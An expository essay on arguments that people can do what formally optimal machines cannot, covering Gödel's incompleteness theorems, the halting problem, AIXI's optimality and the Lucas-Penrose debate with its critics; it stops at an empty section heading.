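# Arguments that humans can do what formally optimal machines cannot

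## What the arguments claim and the logic they rest on

Several well-known arguments in logic, the philosophy of mind and decision theory hold that people can do something that a mathematically defined ideal reasoner cannot. In the most famous, from 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that people see truths a machine cannot prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* covers the dispute that followed. Another argument concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI stands outside the world it acts on, so critics argue that it cannot understand that the world might damage it. A third concerns causal decision theory, which chooses the act with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent following this theory earns less than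 it would by cooperating. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the problems with AIXI and causal decision theory to theories that treat an agent as separate from its surroundings.

### A machine that prints only truths

*World's shortest explanation of Gödel's theorem* (2009), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, retells a small example by the logician Raymond Smullyan. A machine prints strings of symbols, and some strings are statements about what the machine prints. The string `NPR*x` means that the machine will never print x twice in a row, so `NPR*FOO` means that it will never print `FOOFOO`. Replacing x with `NPR*` gives `NPR*NPR*`, which means that the machine will never print `NPR*NPR*`.

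If the machine prints a string that means "this machine never prints this string", it has printed a falsehood. If it never prints that string, the string is true. Someone who is told that the machine prints only truths can therefore name a truth it will never print.

The person's small apparent advantage over the machine depends on being told that the machine prints only truths. Without that information, the person knows only that the machine either prints some falsehood or leaves out some truth.

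The larger arguments have the same structure. Someone defines an ideal reasoner and proves, or at least argues, that it fails at a certain task, which a person then seems to manage. Authors draw different conclusions from this contrast. Lucas concluded that minds are not machines, while others conclude that no machine will ever do the task. A more modest conclusion is that one particular definition of an ideal reasoner leaves something out. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI this way, calling it "a bit of a foil" for the theory they would like to have.

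### Formal systems and computability

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that there must be a mechanical method for telling whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. A computer can therefore check any supposed proof. It can also list every theorem by going through all finite strings of symbols and keeping the ones that pass as proofs. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic by fixed rules thus corresponds to a formal system, which is why the literature switches freely between "machine" and "formal system".

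A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system must be consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false sentences. In classical logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

The standard account of what a machine can do comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing modelled his machine on a person working out a number. It has finitely many internal conditions, reads one square of a paper tape at a time, and can write a symbol, erase one, move a square along or change its condition. A number is computable if such a machine can write out its digits. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a coded description of any other machine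 and reproduces that machine's output. Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent definition by a different route, and logicians generally take the two to capture every mechanical method. In modern terms, something is computable if a program could work it out given unlimited time and memory, so arguments about what a machine cannot compute apply however fast the hardware is.

Listing a system's theorems is weaker than deciding whether a given sentence is a theorem, though. A program that lists the theorems will eventually print every sentence the system proves. But a sentence that has not appeared after a million years may still appear later, so waiting cannot show that the system doesn't prove it.

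### How a diagonal argument works

A diagonal argument takes any given system and constructs a case where that system must fail. A short example concerns programs that predict whether other programs will stop. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) published it in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, "An impossible program". Turing had told him a proof in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten the details.

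Suppose someone offers a tester T. Given any program R, T is supposed to answer True if R eventually stops and False if R runs forever. Write this program, here in modern notation:

```
program P:
    if T(P) is True:  loop forever
    otherwise:        stop
```

P runs the tester, T, on P itself and does the opposite of what T predicts. If T answers True, P loops forever, and if T answers False, P stops, so either answer is wrong. If T never answers, P hangs on its first line, and T has still failed to give a correct answer. Therefore no tester gives a correct answer for every program.

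For every tester there is some program that defeats it, but no single program defeats every tester. For example, if one tester always answers True and another always answers False, one of them is right about any given program. The P that defeats T is designed specifically for T, and any person or program that has T's code can construct P mechanically.

A small change to the trick produces a true sentence without a proof. UNC's computer science handout *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011) starts from a sound logic L that can prove every true statement that a given program halts. It numbers all the programs and defines a program D that, on input i, searches L for a proof that program i never halts on input i, and halts if it finds one. D has its own number, j. If D halted on input j, it would have found a proof that it does not halt on j, but a sound logic cannot prove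 a false statement. So D never halts on j, and L cannot prove this, because D would have found the proof and halted.

### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's first theorem is stated in terms of arithmetic rather than programs, and it requires a weaker assumption than soundness. It covers any formal system F that contains Robinson arithmetic, a set of seven simple axioms about the successor of a number, addition and multiplication. It does not apply to some parts of mathematics, such as the arithmetic of addition alone and elementary Euclidean geometry. Both are complete, meaning that their axioms prove or disprove every sentence in their language.

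Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that the relation "x is a proof of y" became a relation between numbers, which F can check case by case. He then constructed a sentence G, now known as the Gödel sentence of F, for which F proves

$$G \leftrightarrow \neg \mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner G \urcorner),$$

where the right-hand side means that no number codes a proof of G in F. The theorem has two halves:

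- If F is consistent, F does not prove G.
- If F is 1-consistent, F does not prove the negation of G either.

A formal system F is 1-consistent if, roughly, it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with property A", where A is a property that a program can check. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a sentence, slightly different from Gödel's, that F can neither prove nor refute as long as F is consistent in the ordinary sense.

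To prove the first half, suppose F proves G. Then a proof exists, F can verify it, and so F proves Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence above, F also proves the negation of G, which makes F inconsistent. G is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of G. If F is consistent, that claim is true, and so is G.

The theorem shows that if F is consistent, then G is true and F does not prove it. The theorem alone does not justify asserting G. Once F contains a little more arithmetic, this reasoning can be formalized within F, so F proves the sentence "if F is consistent, then G". Since the machine can also prove this conditional, if a person knows something here that the machine cannot prove, it must be that F is consistent.

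The second theorem concerns that part. Cons(F) is the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency. If F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, F does not prove Cons(F). This is because F proves "if Cons(F), then G", so a proof of Cons(F) would yield a proof of G, which the first theorem rules out.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives three conditions that the formula for provability must meet when it is used to express F's consistency. If F proves a sentence, F must also prove that the sentence is provable. F must prove that if A and "if A then B" are both provable, so is B. And F must prove, for each sentence A, that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. Rosser's altered notion of provability does not meet all three conditions, and a system can prove its own "consistency" when consistency is defined using Rosser's notion.

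An exercise in the same textbook shows that a consistent system can be unsound, so consistency alone is not enough reason to believe what a system proves. The exercise assumes that Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, is consistent, and adds the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". By the second theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent. But it proves false statements about arithmetic, including the negation of its own Gödel sentence.

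The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that neither theorem shows that any truth is unprovable in every system. Adding G to F as an axiom gives a new system that proves G in one line but has its own Gödel sentence. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano Arithmetic using a form of induction that Peano Arithmetic cannot justify.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel observed that anyone who perceives a set of axioms to be correct also perceives that they are consistent, and so "has a mathematical insight not derivable from his axioms". But according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), he thought he had established only that either no machine can match the human mind or some mathematical truths lie beyond even an idealised human mind. He believed that no machine can match the mind, but admitted that he had no convincing argument for it.

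### What "optimal" means

AIXI and causal decision theory are also supposed to be optimal. Optimality is always relative to a criterion and to a class of problems or rivals. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) define a policy (a rule that picks an action after any history) as optimal in an environment if, after every possible history, it earns as much expected reward as any policy could. That definition applies to one environment at a time, but AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It therefore maximises expected reward over a weighted mixture of all the environments in a very broad class, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions.

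Under some criteria, calling a policy "optimal" is uninformative. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, including a policy of pressing the same button forever. For any rival to that policy, one can construct an environment that leads both to the point where they first act differently and from then on rewards only the button-presser.

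The weights also matter, and they depend on the programming language used to measure description length. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters fairly little. Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all computable predictors, makes at most a bounded number of extra errors under a different language (when the sequence is computable and deterministic). An agent that acts has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π and describe a "hell" environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They give this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture weight ε/2, for some small ε. While the agent follows π, its observations can't distinguish the two, so their shares of its belief stay at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). With rewards between 0 and 1, deviating has an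 expected value of at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. As long as the expected value of following π is above ε, AIXI follows π, however foolish π may be, and never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards, even though it is still optimal by its own criterion.

The class of environments matters as much as the criterion. AIXI's optimality covers environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that these exclude a world containing a second AIXI, because AIXI is itself not computable. Poor performance in such a world would therefore not contradict any theorem about AIXI. In the dilemma against a copy, by contrast, the dispute is about the criterion, specifically whether to score an act by its effects alone.

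### Four questions to put to every case

An argument against one formal model, such as AIXI, may be sound without applying to any other design. Diagonal arguments construct, for each machine, a case on which that particular machine fails. Turing (1950) granted that catching a machine out in this way gives people a feeling of superiority, but he called it a "petty triumph" over a single machine and saw no question of triumphing over all machines at once.

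A fair comparison between a human and a machine has to specify what information and premises each starts with, and how each got them. Smullyan's observer knew that the machine was truthful. Anyone who asserts the Gödel sentence of F has assumed that F is consistent, and a machine given Cons(F) as an extra axiom proves the same sentence in a few steps.

Besides proving that a machine fails at a task, these arguments need to show that people can do it. Turing complained that his opponents had asserted this "without any sort of proof". For some tasks, one can test it by putting people in the situation and counting how many succeed. For others, the person in the argument is an idealisation too, with unlimited time, perfect memory and no mistakes, and then it is unclear whose abilities the argument describes.

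*Would a machine in the person's place do as well?* The human in these stories usually examines the system from outside, with a full description of it, and a second machine could do the same. A program can also follow the reasoning. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) had a program check a proof that no tester like T exists, though they supplied some of the definitions and intermediate steps. Readers of The Universe of Discourse have since run Smullyan's argument through two other proof checkers, Coq and Agda.

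## Lucas's argument that people see truths a machine cannot prove

Lucas wanted to refute mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he wrote that almost every mathematical logician he had asked admitted to similar thoughts but was reluctant to commit to them before seeing the objections answered. Critics soon raised objections, and most logicians now think the argument fails, though they disagree about where. Lucas took their disagreement as a sign that he was "not entirely wrong".

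### The argument and the contest

Lucas's reasoning has five steps.

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system. It has finitely many parts, so it has finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions. Someone with enough paper could write these down as rules and axioms, and any run of the machine would then be a proof.
2. A machine that models the mind must produce truths of arithmetic, because people can. The sentences it produces as true are the theorems of its formal system.
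3. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
4. People can see that the sentence is true, by standing outside the system and following Gödel's reasoning.
5. The machine therefore cannot do everything a mind can. Since this holds for any machine, no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

The first step has held up well. Lucas allowed his machine a randomiser, provided it chose only between steps the rules already permitted. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, adds that parallel processing, neural networks and machine learning do not change the class of computable functions, so the first step covers them too.

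Lucas expected machines to outdo people in most respects, and he admitted that the question machines cannot answer is "rather niggling". But he argued that one difference is enough to show that a mind and a machine are not the same.

Lucas described the dispute as a game. The mechanist moves first by naming any definite machine. Lucas works out its Gödel sentence and asserts that it is true. The mechanist may then build a second machine that has this sentence as an axiom, but that machine has its own Gödel sentence, which Lucas also asserts. The mechanist may instead add a "Goedelizing operator", which adds Gödel sentences one after another forever. But the operator follows a finite rule, so the machine that contains it still corresponds to a formal system, and Lucas can assert the Gödel sentence of that system too.

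Turing objected that each such win is over only one machine. Lucas replied that a model of the mind has to be one particular machine, so he only needs to beat whichever one the mechanist picks. This reply is correct as far as it goes. If, for every machine, Lucas can see some truth that the machine cannot prove, then he is not any of those machines, even though no single truth is unprovable by all of them. *Human and Machine Logic* (Lucas, 2003) quotes I. J. Good, a critic of the argument, who called the human's victory "a hollow one" because a second computer could do the human's job. Lucas answered that the second computer is not the one he was said to be. The argument therefore depends on step 4, and on whether Lucas can see the truth of the Gödel sentence for every machine that he might be.

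Lucas's argument requires an idealized person, since writing out the Gödel sentence of a machine as complicated as a mind might take more than a lifetime. Everything that one person ever says is also finite, so some machine could reproduce all of it. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a talk from 1990, Lucas (2003) replied that other mathematicians could help with the calculation, and that the question is what a mind could do, not what it has done by the time it dies. This is a reasonable way to frame the question, but it means that nobody can settle it by watching people do arithmetic.

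### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that a system T can itself prove that its Gödel sentence, G, is true if T is consistent. He put the objection more exactly at a discussion at MIT in 1967, which Lucas (2003) describes in *Satan stultified*, an article first published in 1968. Putnam distinguished two claims:

- I can see that, if T is consistent, G is true.
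- If T is consistent, I can see that G is true.

Gödel's reasoning supports the claim that a person can see that if a machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. Lucas needs the claim that if the machine is consistent, a person can see that its Gödel sentence is true, which does not follow. For example, anyone can see that if a sealed envelope contains the ace of spades, it contains a black card. But even if the ace is in there, people can't see that the envelope contains a black card until somebody opens it.

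Following Gödel's proof does not help a person find out whether the theory T is consistent. Krajewski's example is New Foundations, a set theory devised by the logician W. V. Quine. Writing down the sentence that expresses its consistency is routine, yet Lucas treated its consistency as unproved in 1968, and Krajewski still described it as unknown in 2020.

Lucas replied that he gets the missing premise "from the mechanist himself". A mechanist who claims that T is equivalent to Lucas must hold that T is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence and Lucas does not assert every sentence. If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence G. If it can, it is inconsistent and cannot be Lucas. If it cannot, there is a sentence it doesn't prove, so it is consistent and G is true.

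This is clever, but it does not separate people from machines, because, as Krajewski points out, a program could ask the same question and draw the same conclusion from either answer. The mechanist also may not know the answer. Lucas said that such a mechanist "has not done his home-work", which is fair if the mechanist claims to have identified Lucas's program. But mechanism requires only that such a program exists. If nobody knows whether T is consistent, that is no evidence that Lucas isn't T.

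Turing's other complaint was that people make mistakes. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might even be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem puts no limit on what they can prove. Lucas replied that human contradictions are like a machine's occasional malfunctions, not its normal operation. People drop a contradiction when they notice it, he said, and they won't say just anything. He also considered a machine that, on proving both a sentence and its negation, throws out whichever has the longer proof. Such a machine would never settle on a contradiction, but he thought choosing this way was special pleading and not reasoning.

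His reply shows that people don't behave like a machine that prints every sentence, but not that everything they would accept in arithmetic is consistent. A contradiction can be very hard to find, and the logician Gottlob Frege worked carefully and still published an inconsistent system. Lucas admitted this possibility. In 1968 he called belief in one's own consistency "an act of faith", and in 1976, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that people may have to assume they are consistent to think at all. Even if they must, the assumption could still be false, and step 4 requires Lucas to know that the system is consistent.

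### A machine that cannot tell which machine it is

Suppose that human arithmetic is in fact consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that Lucas still could not reach his conclusion. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, an article first published in 1967, rebuilt the argument with every assumption stated. Let S be everything that Lucas can prove, in a sense of "prove" in which only truths can be proved, and let S* be everything that follows logically from S. All of S* is true, so S* is consistent, and Lucas can prove this because he has just done so. Now suppose that there is a program W for which three things hold:

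- (a) Lucas can prove that W's output includes basic arithmetic.
- (b) Lucas can prove that everything W outputs belongs to S*.
- (c) W outputs everything in S*.

By (b), Lucas can prove that W is consistent. By (a), and because he has W's program, he can turn this into the arithmetical sentence Cons(W), so Cons(W) belongs to S*. By (c), W outputs Cons(W). But by Gödel's second theorem, a system like W that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Everything W outputs is in S*, so S* would be inconsistent too, which contradicts the starting point.

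So (a), (b) and (c) cannot all be true. Lucas rejects (c), the claim that a machine can match him. Benacerraf saw that one can equally well keep (c) and reject (a) or (b). Lucas might be a machine whose program is so complicated that he cannot prove the necessary facts about it. In Benacerraf's words, "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one". Lucas also could not prove those facts about any other machine running the same program, even if he could read the whole program.

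Lucas first replied that mechanism is empty if it never specifies which machine he is. That seems wrong, because the claim that a safe has a combination is not empty even if nobody can work the combination out. His second reply was that Benacerraf's mechanist says Lucas is some machine, even though for each particular machine there is an argument that he is not that one. But Lucas has such an argument only for machines he can show to be consistent, and Benacerraf suggested that Lucas's own program might not be one of them.

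Krajewski illustrates the possibility with a story about robots that evolve on the Moon. After many generations a robot called Luke appears, whose mathematical abilities exactly match Lucas's. Luke is a machine, but nobody can analyse his program or show that he and Lucas are equivalent. Luke could also apply Lucas's argument to Lucas, and he would probably find it just as convincing. Gödel had allowed for something similar in 1972, when he told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, without being able to prove the equivalence.

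Benacerraf also doubted his own reconstruction. It assumes that whatever Lucas can prove is true, and that Lucas can prove this. Suppose the sentence K means "Lucas cannot prove K". If Lucas could prove K, K would be true, so he could not prove it. Therefore he cannot prove K. But this reasoning is a proof of K, and Lucas can follow it, so he can prove K. This contradiction does not depend on any assumption about machines, so the unrestricted notion of what a person can prove, which Lucas's argument seems to need, is itself problematic.

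C. H. Whiteley had made a simpler point of this kind five years earlier in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), which called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and anyone else can say so. By the standard of the contest, every other person has beaten Lucas, and so has a tape recorder playing the sentence, but nobody would conclude that these people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

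A defender of Lucas could answer that Whiteley's sentence is only a relative of the liar paradox, while a Gödel sentence is an ordinary statement about numbers. Lucas drew this distinction in 1990 when he compared Gödel's sentence with "This statement is untrue". The distinction has some merit, because the meaning of a Gödel sentence is much clearer. However, it doesn't explain why being unable to assert a sentence about oneself should show a lack of insight in a machine but not in Lucas.

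### Adding consistency statements to arithmetic again and again

The strongest evidence for Lucas is that people really can go beyond any particular system that they trust. Start with Peano Arithmetic. Someone who believes its axioms should also believe that they are consistent, so that person can add the consistency statement as a new axiom and then do the same again:

$$T_0 = \text{Peano Arithmetic}, \qquad T_{n+1} = T_n + \mathrm{Cons}(T_n).$$

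Each system proves something the previous one could not. If the axioms of $T_n$ are true, then $T_n$ is consistent, so the axioms of $T_{n+1}$ are also true. Anyone who trusts Peano Arithmetic therefore has reason to trust every system in the sequence.

A machine can do this too, since a short loop prints the axioms of all these systems. Call the combined system $T_\omega$, where ω (omega) is the first ordinal after all the finite numbers. Ordinals extend counting beyond the finite. All the axioms of $T_\omega$ are true, but it does not prove Cons($T_\omega$). A person can add that statement to get $T_{\omega+1}$, then go on to $T_{\omega+2}$, and so on to $T_{\omega\cdot 2}$, which combines all the earlier systems.

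Most of these steps are routine, but the steps at ordinals like ω and ω·2, which have no immediate predecessor, are difficult. A consistency statement is about a definite set of axioms, so someone must first find a single program that prints all the axioms collected so far. At ω a simple loop is enough. At ω·2 a second loop has to follow the first, at ω² one loop has to run inside another, and further on each stage needs a new idea. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no program can produce names for all the ordinals needed here. Any fixed rule for continuing therefore fails at some point, and a person who follows it gets stuck at the same point as a machine. Someone may then think of a better rule, but that rule also fails eventually. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter concluded that every human being eventually reaches a limit too.

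Lucas thought Hofstadter had misunderstood the contest, because the mechanist has to come up with names for new ordinals, whereas the mind "needs only to go on to the next one". But although writing down the next consistency statement is easy, knowing that it is true requires knowing that the mechanist's system is consistent. That may depend on whether the mechanist's notation really describes an ordinal. Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939 and regarded recognising such notations as a matter of intuition, not a mechanical step. Lucas cited this in support of his argument, but nobody has shown that human intuition recognises every valid notation.

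To keep adding consistency statements safely, a person has to know that each system's theorems are true, which is harder to know than that the system is consistent. For example, Peano Arithmetic with the added false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" is a consistent system, but it proves its own inconsistency. Adding its true consistency statement therefore produces a contradiction.

In *Lucas against Mechanism*, first published in 1969, the philosopher David Lewis (2003) worked out exactly what a person who never got stuck could prove. He defined "Lucas arithmetic" as everything that follows from Peano's axioms by ordinary logic and one extra rule: from any set of sentences that some machine outputs, infer the statement that the set is consistent. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, so all of Lucas arithmetic is true if Peano's axioms are. No machine can output exactly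 this set. If one did, the extra rule would put the set's own consistency statement into the set, and by Gödel's second theorem the set would be inconsistent.

So if Lucas can produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he is not a machine. Lewis saw no reason to believe he can. Some of the proofs are infinitely long. Even to check the finite ones, Lucas would need to tell whether a given machine outputs exactly a given set of sentences. A general method for that would also decide whether any program halts, which no program can do. Lewis wrote that anyone with such an ability "can beat the steam drill", meaning outdo a machine. He agreed that Lucas is justified in going beyond Peano Arithmetic, but a machine can go beyond it too.

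### What the accusation changes

In a rejoinder first published in 1970 and also titled *Lucas against Mechanism*, Lucas (2003) said that he needed only one theorem for each machine, not the whole of Lucas arithmetic, because the mechanist must first say which machine Lucas is supposed to be. Lewis (1979) replied in *Lucas Against Mechanism II* that if accusing Lucas of being a machine changes what Lucas asserts, it may also change what the machine outputs.

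Suppose that Lucas is machine M. When nobody accuses him of being a machine, his output, O, is ordinary arithmetic, which Lewis grants is all true. When someone accuses him of being M, he produces O plus a new sentence, φ, which expresses the consistency of M's output. M therefore has two outputs, one before the accusation and one after it, and φ could be about either.

If φ is about O, it is true, since O is true. M also produces φ when accused, but this causes no contradiction, because a larger set of sentences can include the statement that a smaller set is consistent. If φ is about the output after the accusation, that output contains φ itself, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent and φ is false. Lucas also has no good reason to assert φ in this case, since he would have to assume φ to argue for it. Lucas could therefore be M whichever set φ is about.

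Lucas replied in 1984 that if someone claims he is M, he can suppose that M does arithmetic as he does, and can see on that supposition that M's Gödel sentence is true. This is a good reason to accept the φ about O, but M can produce that φ too.

### A policy that leads to contradiction

Lucas could hope to fill the gaps behind these objections. Krajewski proves the stronger result that anyone who follows Lucas's method as a general policy ends up asserting an inconsistent set of sentences. The result builds on earlier work by Wang, Judson Webb and G. Lee Bowie, and its proof is a short diagonal argument.

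List all the machines as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Lucas's policy is a function F. When the mechanist names machine number n, Lucas answers with an arithmetical sentence F(n). Krajewski assumes only three things:

- A program can compute F.
- F gives an answer for every consistent machine, and possibly for some inconsistent ones.
- If machine n is consistent, F(n) is a sentence that machine n does not produce.

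The answers don't have to be Gödel sentences, or even true. Let A be the set of all the answers F gives, and suppose A is consistent. Since a program can compute F, a program can also list A by running F on every machine number in parallel. That program is one of the machines on the list, say number k. Its output is A, which is consistent, so F gives an answer for machine k. By the third assumption, F(k) is not in A. But A contains every answer F gives, including F(k), so A cannot be consistent.

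Lucas's answers are Gödel sentences, and those of consistent machines are all true, so they cannot contradict each other. The contradiction must therefore arise because Lucas answered an inconsistent machine, whose Gödel sentence is false. No program would let him answer all the consistent machines and no others, because his answers would then all be true and A would be consistent, which the theorem rules out. If he follows a program and answers only when he is sure that a machine is consistent, he avoids the contradiction but leaves some consistent machines unanswered, and he might be one of them for all the argument shows.

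Lucas would dispute the first assumption. In 1990 he distinguished between the argument against a particular machine, which a program can carry out, and a general style of arguing, which a mind can learn even though nobody can fully specify it. Krajewski answers that finding a machine's Gödel sentence is a definite mathematical procedure with no informal step. If Lucas also uses some other ability that no program can match, he has assumed what he set out to prove. Webb had described the same dilemma in 1980, arguing that once an anti-mechanist's method is definite enough to be sure of, a machine can carry it out.

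Lucas could still be right that minds are not machines, since Krajewski's theorem shows only that this method cannot prove it. People might also be inconsistent machines, or consistent machines that cannot prove the arithmetical sentence expressing their own consistency, because Gödel's theorem rules out only consistent machines that prove that sentence. This limit applies to every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and it would apply to people if their arithmetic is such a system.

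## Penrose's argument from knowing that one's own reasoning is sound

Lucas needed to know that a machine's arithmetic is consistent before he could say that its Gödel sentence is true, and he had no general way to find out. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose instead based this knowledge on people's trust in their own methods of proof. Anyone who supposes that a machine uses exactly those methods should then trust the machine as well. This argument avoids several objections to Lucas, but it requires a reasoner to be certain of its own reliability, and that certainty causes problems even for reasoners that are not machines.

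### Procedures that people know to be sound

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued much as Lucas had, but used Turing's result about halting programs in place of Gödel's theorem. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) begins with a more careful version. Suppose that mathematicians use some procedure A to establish that programs run forever, and that A is sound, meaning that it is never wrong. A diagonal construction then gives a program that runs forever, although A never establishes this. Anyone who knows that A is sound can work out that the program runs forever, so that person must be using more than A. Penrose concluded that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm".

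In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, his review of the book, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) accepted this conclusion but did not think it threatened artificial intelligence, because human reasoning might be a sound formal system F that people cannot show to be sound. Penrose had tried to rule this out by arguing that F consists of axioms and rules, that people can see each axiom is true, and that they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replied that F might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can rewrite such a program as axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the brain.

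Penrose (1996) replied to nine reviewers in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* that he had meant to show only that such an F is far-fetched, because it would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory and nothing in our ancestors' lives could have selected for that. He thought natural selection had favoured a general ability to understand. This is plausible, but a general ability could also be computational, and his point about evolution gives no reason to think otherwise.

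Penrose tied trust in a formal system to seeing that its axioms are true of a realm of mathematical objects. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995) objected in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that logicians can also justify a system by reducing its consistency to that of a system they have better reasons to accept. He reported that all the mathematics science uses appears to fit into a system that reduces to Peano Arithmetic in this way.

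Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Gödel's theorem added nothing to the case against it. He found the model implausible because mathematicians find proofs through insight and rules of thumb, never by listing every possible proof and checking its conclusion. He was surely right about how people work, but Penrose's claim is about which truths people could reach by any method. A program doesn't have to search through every possible proof either.

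*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* adds a formal obstacle to repairing Lucas's policy by requiring soundness instead of consistency. It shows that if a program answers every sound machine with a sentence that machine does not prove, then the program's answers, taken together, are not sound. The same holds if soundness is replaced by any other property.

Penrose admitted that people might follow an algorithm they cannot know, or that their reasoning might be unsound. "All right, these are logical possibilities", he wrote, and asked whether they were plausible. The simple argument had been enough to convince him when he first heard it in a Cambridge logic course in 1952 or 1953. His own view at the time was close to what people now call strong AI.

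### Supposing "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, which Chalmers thought most reviewers had missed. Part of it appears as a dialogue between a robot mathematician and its maker. "I am F" is short for the claim that F captures every method of proof that people could in principle use with complete certainty. The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
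3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On the supposition, this axiom is true. Adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound.
4. A sound system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence of F′, written G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. In steps 1 to 4, I have proved the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′) is true".
6. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can prove, including this conditional. F′ contains F and has the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′).
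7. Step 6 contradicts step 4, so I am not F. Since F could have been any formal system, no formal system captures my methods.

Once I suppose that I am F, the soundness of F follows from the soundness of my own reasoning, so nobody has to examine F to discover that it is sound. Benacerraf's point that a machine may be unable to tell which machine it is therefore does not immediately answer Penrose, who only supposes that he is F and draws out the consequences.

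Steps 5 and 6 are also new. Penrose's reasoning leads the larger system F′ to prove its own Gödel sentence, whereas proving the Gödel sentence of the smaller system F would be expected and harmless. Chalmers admitted that he was tempted to ask why F could not reason in the same way. According to step 6 it could, and this produces the contradiction.

Chalmers summarised the argument as starting from "I know that I am F". It would then show that people could never discover which system they are, even by studying the brain. Penrose answered that the argument needs only the supposition "I am F", and that it therefore shows that people are not F.

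### Mathematicians who make mistakes

The computer scientist Drew McDermott rejected step 2. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, gave the example of Alfred Kempe, who in 1879 published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. Nobody published the flaw in Kempe's proof until 1890. Penrose had tried to exclude such cases by counting only "unassailable" conclusions, but McDermott could not see how a standard could be both informal and guaranteed to be accurate.

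McDermott also distinguished believing that a program produces one's reasoning from believing that the program's conclusions are true, two beliefs that Penrose had conflated. A program could answer every statement P with "P and not-P". The rules governing the computer's internal states would be consistent, since they never put it in two states at once, yet everything it printed would be a contradiction. If someone gave McDermott a listing of the program that embodied him, he would expect it to contain mistakes. Penrose's robot could have said the same, but in the dialogue it goes insane because it refuses to doubt its infallibility.

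Penrose replied that he was concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle, and that they can correct their errors by an ideal standard. He warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding would come crashing to the ground". This seems exaggerated. Frege's system was inconsistent, but science continued and mathematicians repaired the damage. Reasoning can be reliable enough for science without meeting step 2's requirement that it be sound in every case.

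Penrose also granted that it might seem reasonable to think that actual mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. He then asked how a computational being could have access to such an ideal. But a program can approach a standard that no program meets. For example, although no program can determine for every program whether it halts, one that runs them all in parallel will keep finding more that do.

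Chalmers granted that people are sound and asked what would follow if they were certain of it. He did not want to rely on human error to answer the argument. If error were its only flaw, he reasoned, no sound machine could match human arithmetic, and people would have to be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true, which he found implausible.

### The paradox of knowledge

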